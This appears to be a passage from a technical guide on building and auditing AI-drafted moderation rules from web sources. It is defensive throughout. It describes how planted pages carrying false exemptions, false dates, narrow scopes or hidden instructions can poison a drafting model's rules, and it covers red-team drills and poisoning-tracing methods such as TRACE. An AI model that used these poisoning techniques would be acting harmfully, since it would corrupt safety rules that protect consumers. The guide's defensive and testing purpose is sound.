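All these methods were designed for questions with one correct answer. Two safety rules can differ and both be correct if they apply in different countries, at different times or to different products. A system therefore has to put rules into a common form to tell whether they conflict. The form needs a condition (when the rule applies), a decision (allow, block or escalate) and any exceptions. It should also record the country, date and products, much as ShieldAgent records the scope of each policy.

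The table does this for three rules about the word "guaranteed". Deep Policy Research drafted the first, and the other two come from the invented blog and the bond seller's invented guide.

| | Regulator's page | Marketing blog | Compliance guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | The word suggests little or no risk | The word appears | The word appears |
| Decision | Block | Block | Block |
| Exception | The risk really is low | None | A risk notice appears |
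| Products | Investments | All financial products | All financial products |
| Country | New Zealand | Not stated | Britain |
| Date | October 2021 | Not stated | 2026 |

All three rules have the same decision, so a simple comparison might merge them as duplicates. They differ in their exceptions, which becomes clear when each rule is applied to particular advertisements. As in the examples so far, the regulator's rule is assumed to cover savings accounts too.

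| Advertisement with "guaranteed" | Regulator's page | Marketing blog | Compliance guide | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property bond, no risk notice | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| Property bond, risk notice | Block | Block | Allow | Block |
| Insured savings account, no risk notice | Allow | Block | Block | Block |
| Insured savings account, risk notice | Allow | Block | Allow | Allow |

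The majority is right about the property bond but wrong about the insured savings account without a risk notice, because only the regulator's rule has the correct exception. A weighted vote fixes this. If the regulator has a reliability of 0.9 and the others have 0.6 each, allowing the advertisement gets a weight of 2.20 and blocking it gets 0.81. But the correct exception would still lose if four more independent blogs repeated the absolute ban.

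The blog forbids every use of the word, so it counts as a vote against the exception. A page that only warns about misleading words, without mentioning low-risk products, should count as an abstention. Most summaries leave exceptions out, so if a system counted every such page as a vote against, exceptions would rarely survive.

The regulator's rule is for New Zealand and the compliance guide claims to be about Britain, so strictly the two don't conflict. A system that separated the rules by country would have only the guide as a source on Britain and would accept its exemption without a vote. An attacker could exploit this by choosing a country or product that no other page in the results covers. A false date could also work, much like the false updates in ToxicRAG.

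So a claim about scope needs its own evidence. Before accepting a rule that would be the only one for its country, the system could search for that country's regulator. In this case it would find the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, which sets its own conditions for using the word "guaranteed". The system would then have to weigh the compliance guide against the handbook of the body that writes the rules.

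Voting isn't well suited to legal requirements. The Financial Conduct Authority decides what its handbook says, however many forum pages disagree. The system should find the official wording and use other pages only to help interpret it. Voting makes more sense for facts that no authority decides, such as whether players use "go feed the gulls" as a threat. On that question, six independent forum pages may be better evidence than a regulator.

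Exceptions need a stricter standard than the rest of a rule, because a short false one can undo a correct prohibition. An organisation could accept an exception from a single source if that source has the authority to create it, and have a person review all others. It would then accept the regulator's exemption for low-risk products even if no other source repeated it, but would not accept the bond seller's exemption for risk notices without review, however many websites repeated it.

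## Testing, approving and updating the rules

Good sources and careful weighting make a wrong rule less likely, but a draft can still contain one, so an organisation should test each draft before the reader model uses it. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks, because a program can compare a quotation with a page almost instantly, while a specialist may need several minutes to judge one rule.

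### Checking each rule against its source

The system stores a provenance record with a rule to show where the rule came from. The record below is for the rule about "guaranteed". The rule, the page and the date of its last update are real, and the other entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Do not use "guaranteed", "stable", "certain" or "secured" to imply low or no risk, unless the risk really is low |
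| Number and version | Finance 14, version 3 |
| Source | Financial Markets Authority, *Misleading advertising of investment products* |
| Type and country | Regulator, New Zealand |
| Page last updated | October 2021 |
| Page read | 2 September 2026 |
| Saved copy | File name and hash |
| Quotation | The sentence listing the four words, up to "misleading if the investment is not low risk" |
| String match | Passed |
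| Support | Partial: the page warns investors but does not forbid anything |
| Rules merged into this one | None |
| Approved by | Two reviewers, 9 September 2026 |

The program that fetches the page should fill in the address and save a copy of the page, because models often get addresses wrong. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten models and agents cited. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the addresses didn't work. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, so they had probably never existed. For OpenAI's deep-research agent, about two-thirds of the dead addresses had once led to real pages. With a saved copy, a reviewer can still check a rule after its page has disappeared.

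A program then searches the saved copy for the quotation. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accepts three kinds of match. An exact match is identical in every character, a normalised match ignores capitalisation and minor differences in symbols and formatting, and an elided match allows an ellipsis in the middle. Elided quotations are risky in safety rules because the missing words may contain an exception.

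A quotation can fail an exact-match check even if the model didn't invent it. In *VetScore* (2026), a test of answers to veterinary questions, 93% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's quotations matched the source exactly, compared with 42% of Mistral Small 4's. Most of the quotations that didn't match differed in formatting or paraphrased the source faithfully. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports that 90% of 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals matched, and that some of the rest failed only because the database stored quotation marks differently.

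A drafting system should therefore hold back a rule with an unmatched quotation until a person has looked at it. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a similar safeguard in a system that compares new research papers with earlier ones. If the system can't find the evidence for a claim that an earlier paper undermines a new one, it automatically downgrades the claim.

Finding a quotation on a page is much easier than establishing that it supports the rule. Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave 14 models 222 medical questions and the relevant sections of clinical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 supplied verbatim quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. The best model, GPT-5-mini, reached 78.3%. When the researchers searched the same sections for better quotations, Claude Opus 5's figure rose to 85.1%, so the evidence was usually there and the model had quoted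 too little of it. A drafting model might do better if its prompt required separate quotations for the rule's condition, its decision and each exception.

Small details need checking too. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes a report that claimed Britain's competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The report cited the authority's own page, which gave the date as 3 November. A similar mistake in a safety rule could put a requirement into force in the wrong year.

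An organisation still has to do this work even if its drafting system has a good benchmark score. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark for deep-research agents checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

### Redrafting without one source

A quotation may support a rule that the drafting model would have written anyway. To find out whether a rule depends on a page, an organisation can remove the page, draft the rules again and compare the results. The second run should reuse the queries and the other pages saved from the first. Deep Policy Research bases each round's queries on the rules it already has, so with live searches one missing page could change all the later queries and the pages they return.

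Suppose a draft allows the word "guaranteed" if the product is low-risk or a risk notice appears. The invented results below show what happens when the program removes each of three pages and applies the new rules to 1,000 advertisements.

| Page removed | Change in the rule | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| None (repeat of the first draft) | Wording only | 4 |
| Marketing blog | Wording only | 5 |
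| Regulator's page | Loses the low-risk exemption | 43 |
| Compliance guide | Loses the risk-notice exemption | 51 |

The first row shows how much the verdicts vary when no page is missing. *Case as Judge* (2026) points out that even minor changes in a policy's wording can alter decisions about the same content, so the other rows have to be compared with this baseline. Removing the blog changed the verdicts no more than this normal variation. The regulator's page and the compliance guide both had a large influence, but the test can't show whether either should have. A reviewer still has to notice that one exemption depends entirely on a page with no authority to create it.

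The test also fails when several pages contain the same claim. If the bond seller published two compliance guides, removing only one would leave the exemption in place, so the program should remove all the pages that contain the exemption at the same time.

Removing 300 pages one at a time would take 300 drafts. To find the page responsible for a single clause, the program can instead remove half the pages, check whether the clause still appears in the new draft, and repeat the process within the half that contains the responsible page. This takes about nine drafts if only one page is responsible.

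The drafting model may also take a rule from its training data instead of the retrieved passages. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured this by replacing a fact, usually a date, with a false one throughout the passages. If the model still gave the original fact, it was relying on its training. Across six models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims. The four larger models still attached a citation to at least 89% of these claims.

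Checking whether a passage supported the claim didn't reveal which claims came from memory. Removing one passage at a time worked only slightly better, ranking a remembered claim as more suspicious than one from the passages 54% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

An organisation can make the same kind of substitution in its saved pages. For example, it could change an insurance limit of $100,000 to $130,000 everywhere, including in page titles, and redraft the rules. If the new rule still gives $100,000, the model is relying on its memory, and removing the page wouldn't have removed the rule.

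The choice of false value affects the result. Qwen2.5-7B ignored false dates in 4.6% of cases when they were off by two to five years and in 16.3% when they were off by at least 120 years. A capable model may also detect the change. Qwen2.5-14B gave both values and objected to the source in about a quarter of cases.

### Testing for both kinds of error

The next check compares the reader model's verdicts with correct labels on harmful and harmless items. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company does this with a "golden set" that specialists label. The set is small because specialists' time is expensive, so Pinterest over-represents rare and difficult items in it. A program looks for new items unlike those already in the set. The company measures both how often harmful items are missed and how often harmless ones are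 flagged. It has found that language models moderate about as well as one non-expert reviewer, but not as well as the specialists.

Adding extra harmful items to a test set raises a rule's measured precision even if its error rates stay the same. In the earlier example of 1,000 financial advertisements, the correct rule caught 60% of harmful ones and wrongly blocked 2.2% of harmless ones, for a precision of 0.75. On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless advertisements, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.96. An organisation with a balanced test set should therefore report the two error rates, or adjust the precision to match real traffic.

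A random test set has the opposite problem, because it can easily miss a narrow exception. If an exception applies to 1 in 2,000 advertisements, the probability that a random set of 1,000 contains none of them is:

(1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 = 0.61

In that case, the F1 score would be the same whether the exception was right or wrong. If the test included one relevant advertisement, and the wrong exception caused the rule to miss it, the score would fall only slightly, from 0.67 in the earlier example to 0.66. Yet on a platform with ten million advertisements, the exception would affect 5,000 of them. The organisation would need about 6,000 random advertisements for a 95% chance of including at least one that the exception affects.

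Writing test cases for each clause of the draft is more efficient. For each exception, somebody writes a pair of advertisements that differ only in whether the exception applies, and a specialist labels them without seeing the draft. For the risk-notice exemption, the pair would be two advertisements for the same property bond, one with the notice and one without. The specialist would block both, while the draft would allow the one with the notice. A test based only on the organisation's existing rules would probably miss this disagreement, because nobody would have thought to test such an exemption.

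Some rules may never affect a verdict in the test. Majumdar and colleagues found that when models explained their moderation decisions, they cited only a few of a policy's rules and never mentioned many of the others. A team can count how often the model cites each rule in its own tests and write extra test cases for the rules it never cites.

#### What AgentSpec's 95.56% measures

*AgentSpec* reports a test of rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote to prevent a household robot from performing dangerous tasks. The test shows why it is important to report both kinds of error clearly. The abstract gives a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, but the two labels appear to be swapped.

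In the detailed results, 95.56% is recall, the share of risky tasks that the rules stopped, and it fits 215 of the 225 cases that o1 hadn't seen. The researchers included safe tasks when they calculated the 70.96% figure, which fits 215 correct stops out of 303 and would be precision. If this is right, the rules also stopped 88 safe tasks. One rule banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. The abstract implies that fewer than one stop in 20 was a mistake, but the true figure was probably almost three in ten.

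The model-written rules also stopped 87.26% of risky computer programs. The researchers report no equivalent test on harmless programs, so it is unclear how much legitimate work the rules would block. Some rules failed because o1 had copied its examples too closely. For instance, a rule about deleting sensitive files might protect only the files named in the examples.

### Planting pages on purpose

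An organisation can measure its resistance to attack by planting pages itself. It should do this in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the drafting system) so that no false rule reaches the real rule set. A program can add the planted page to the search results, much as Dong and colleagues did in *SAFESEARCH*.

The planted pages should include one with a false exemption, one with a condition that is too broad, one with a hidden instruction and one that has changed since it was approved. For each trial, the team records whether the planted text reached the model, whether the false claim entered the finished rule set and whether it changed any verdicts.

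If an attack fails in all 60 independent trials of a drill, it could still succeed up to about 5% of the time, at 95% confidence. If the true success rate is p, the probability of no success in 60 trials is (1 − p)^60, which equals 5% when p is 4.9%. The team would need about 300 trials without a success to lower this limit to 1%.

Trials in which the planted page never reached the model don't show whether the model would adopt the page's claims. If the page reached the model in only 36 of the 60 trials, the upper limit for adoption is 8%. Testing one planted page 60 times shows only how the system handles that page, while a real attacker can try others. If each new page has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 51% for an attacker who plants 14.

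### What human reviewers can approve

People should make the final decision on each rule, but the evaluation by Wu and colleagues shows that experienced reviewers can disagree about what makes a good one. The percentages of zero scores for clarity mentioned earlier (3% for harassment and 35% for self-harm) appear to be percentages of ratings, not of rules, since the 207 harassment ratings fit 69 rules rated three times each.

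The share of rules with a problem may therefore be higher. For harassment, between three and seven of the 69 rules received at least one of the seven zeros. For self-harm, at least 15 of about 42 rules, and possibly all of them, received at least one of the 44 zeros.

Agreement on the finance rules was close to chance or below it. Wu and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

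κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On the finance rules, the reviewers agreed about clarity 54.0% of the time. Chance alone would have produced 52.2%, so kappa was 0.04. Kappa was −0.14 for relevance and −0.13 for usefulness to Taboola. For clarity in other domains, it was 0.63 on harassment and 0.78 on misrepresentation. Agreement on finance, the domain with the most rules, therefore falls well short of the moderate to substantial agreement that Wu and colleagues report overall.

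The finance data also contain an error. The standard deviation of marks from 0 to 2 can't be much higher than 1, but the published figure for usefulness is 1.13. Both this figure and the published average would be consistent with one mark having been entered as 22 instead of 2. The error hardly matters here, but an approval form should reject marks outside the allowed range.

None of the three questions was about the source. The bond seller's exemption for risk notices is clear, relevant and easy to apply, so it could have received top marks. A better form would show reviewers the quotation in context, the type of source, the country and a few advertisements whose verdicts the rule changes. Reviewers would then judge whether the quotation supports the rule and whether the publisher has the authority to make such a rule.

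Reviewers should rate the rules separately before they discuss them. Pinterest treats low agreement among reviewers as a sign that a policy is ambiguous or that training has failed. If reviewers agree with each other but not with the specialists, Tian and colleagues suspect that the reviewers share a misunderstanding, which calls for retraining.

Reviewing the finance draft's approximately 163 rules at five minutes each would take nearly 14 hours, so it makes sense to start with exceptions, rules from a single source and rules that change many verdicts.

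### Tracing a bad output to planted text

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to automate the search for the text behind a wrong answer in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*. Their method, TRACE, examines the retrieved documents before the model answers. It calculates how strongly each word in a document affects the probability that the model will begin its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". It keeps the five most influential words (strictly, tokens) in each document and looks for those that recur in several documents. For each recurring phrase, it then calculates which words most influence the model to produce that phrase. If the same words recur again, it raises an alert.

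The researchers tested TRACE against the *PoisonedRAG* attack, with five planted documents per question. With balanced settings, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and wrongly flagged 13% of clean questions. It also identified the attacker's intended answer in most of the attacks it detected.

At these error rates, most of TRACE's alerts would be false in practice because attacks are rare. If 10 questions in 10,000 were attacked, TRACE would raise about nine correct alerts and 1,300 false ones. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend it only as a first screening step.

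TRACE is also poorly suited to rule drafting. It looks for agreement between documents, which is what several regulators with the same rule would produce. On 17 questions where at least three honest passages supported the same answer, its false alarm rate rose to 39%. Its tests didn't cover cases like a single planted compliance guide. The method also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it wouldn't work with a model available to an organisation only through an online service.

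Starting from a rule that somebody already suspects may be more useful. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, which begins with a question and a reported wrong answer. It retrieves the most relevant texts, identifies the ones that caused the wrong answer and repeats the search until it finds no more poisoned texts among the top results. An organisation could run this kind of search on its saved pages. The method in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces a wrong answer to individual characters, which could help find a dozen planted words in a long forum thread.

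### Releasing a new version

The reader model should use a frozen version of the rules until the organisation approves another. The drafting model can continue to search, but its findings should go into the next draft. If the reader model searched the web during moderation, its information would be more recent, but nobody would have checked it. The AgentREVEAL tests by Nawal and colleagues also suggest that even an accurate page can weaken a model's safeguards when it arrives with a harmful request.

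Before each release, reviewers need to know what has changed. Comparing the texts is a start, but a small edit can have a large effect. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which two versions produce different outcomes:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g_old(x) and g_new(x) are the outcomes for the same request x, such as allow, block or escalate. In the earlier example of a vague exemption, both versions of the rule blocked 80 of 1,000 advertisements. The new version blocked 15 fewer harmful advertisements and 15 more harmless ones, so at least 30 outcomes changed and D was at least 0.03.

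D doesn't require correct labels, so an organisation can calculate it on far more items than its specialists could label. It could run 100,000 recent advertisements through both versions without enforcing the new one. An exception that applied to 1 in 2,000 would affect about 50 of them. Reviewers would need to read only the advertisements whose verdicts had changed.

A high D isn't necessarily bad, because the new rules may be better. D also doesn't count mistakes common to both versions, or cases where the outcome stays the same but the reason changes. For example, an advertiser might still be blocked, but under a rule that has nothing to do with the advertisement.

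*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that newer model versions can be more accurate on average but still get some questions wrong that older versions got right. No single signal predicted which questions these would be. The study tested changes to models, not rules, but an organisation will sometimes change its reader model too.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures. The organisation reruns this set whenever the model, the prompt, the search ranking or the document collection changes, then accepts the update or rolls it back. When the rules change, some correct answers change too, so Pinterest links each label to a fixed version of its policy and relabels items under the new version. This separates the effect of the new policy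 from mistakes in applying it.

### Delays, rollback and withdrawn sources

A new page shouldn't support a rule immediately. An organisation could, for example, wait until the relevant text has stayed unchanged in its saved copies for 30 days. The delay gives others time to remove a false edit. It should start when the system first saves the text, because an attacker can put any date on a page.

Waiting is risky because new forms of abuse can do most of their harm in the first few weeks. Official announcements from regulators could skip the delay. For other urgent cases, the organisation could issue a temporary rule that sends items to a person and expires after a month. No reasonable delay would catch everything, because the hoaxes on Chinese Wikipedia lasted for over a decade.

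The organisation should keep every approved version of the rules and record which version produced each verdict. If a version proves faulty, the organisation can then restore an earlier one and review the advertisements affected. A full rollback would also remove any good rules released with the faulty ones, so the system should also be able to disable a single rule or exception.

When a publisher retracts a page, the organisation can search its provenance records for every rule based on that page. If a drafting system had read South Africa's draft AI policy in the 16 days before its withdrawal, this search would list the affected rules. A rule with another independent source could stay in force after a review, but the organisation should suspend a rule that has no other independent source. For a merged rule, it should remove only the part that came from the retracted page. A dead link alone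 isn't a reason to withdraw a rule, because websites often move or delete accurate pages.

The withdrawn rule could return in the next draft, from the drafting model's memory or from a website that copied the retracted page. The organisation should therefore keep a list of withdrawn claims and have a person review any new rule that repeats one.

### Investigating one suspicious rule

Suppose investors complain about advertisements for "guaranteed" property bonds, and the moderation team finds that the rules allow the word in any advertisement with a risk notice. The team should first limit the harm and then look for the cause, starting with the quickest checks.

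1. **Contain the problem.** Send every advertisement that relies on the exemption to a person, and keep the current rules, saved pages and logs as evidence.
2. **Confirm that the rule is responsible.** Run the advertisements through the reader model with and without the exemption. If the verdicts stay the same, the fault is probably in the reader model or another rule.
3. **Check the provenance record.** Find the quotation in the saved copy and judge whether it supports the exemption. If it doesn't, the drafting model may have introduced the mistake when it extracted or merged the rules.
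4. **Examine the page.** Compare the saved copy with the current page and any archived versions. Find out who publishes the site, when the exemption first appeared and whether the domain has changed hands.
5. **Look for independent support.** *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) includes instructions for a model that does this. The model searches for the specific numbers, dates and studies behind a claim, checks the institution it names and distrusts the page's own address. It may also accept a claim from memory, which is unsafe for rules because the law may have changed. For a legal exemption, the regulator's current text should settle the question.
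6. **Find out how far the damage extends.** Draft the rules again without the page and any others that make the same claim. Then list all the other rules that came from the same site.
7. **Repair the rules.** Remove the exemption, add the property bond advertisements to the fixed test set and put the new version through the normal approval process. Then review the advertisements that the old version allowed.
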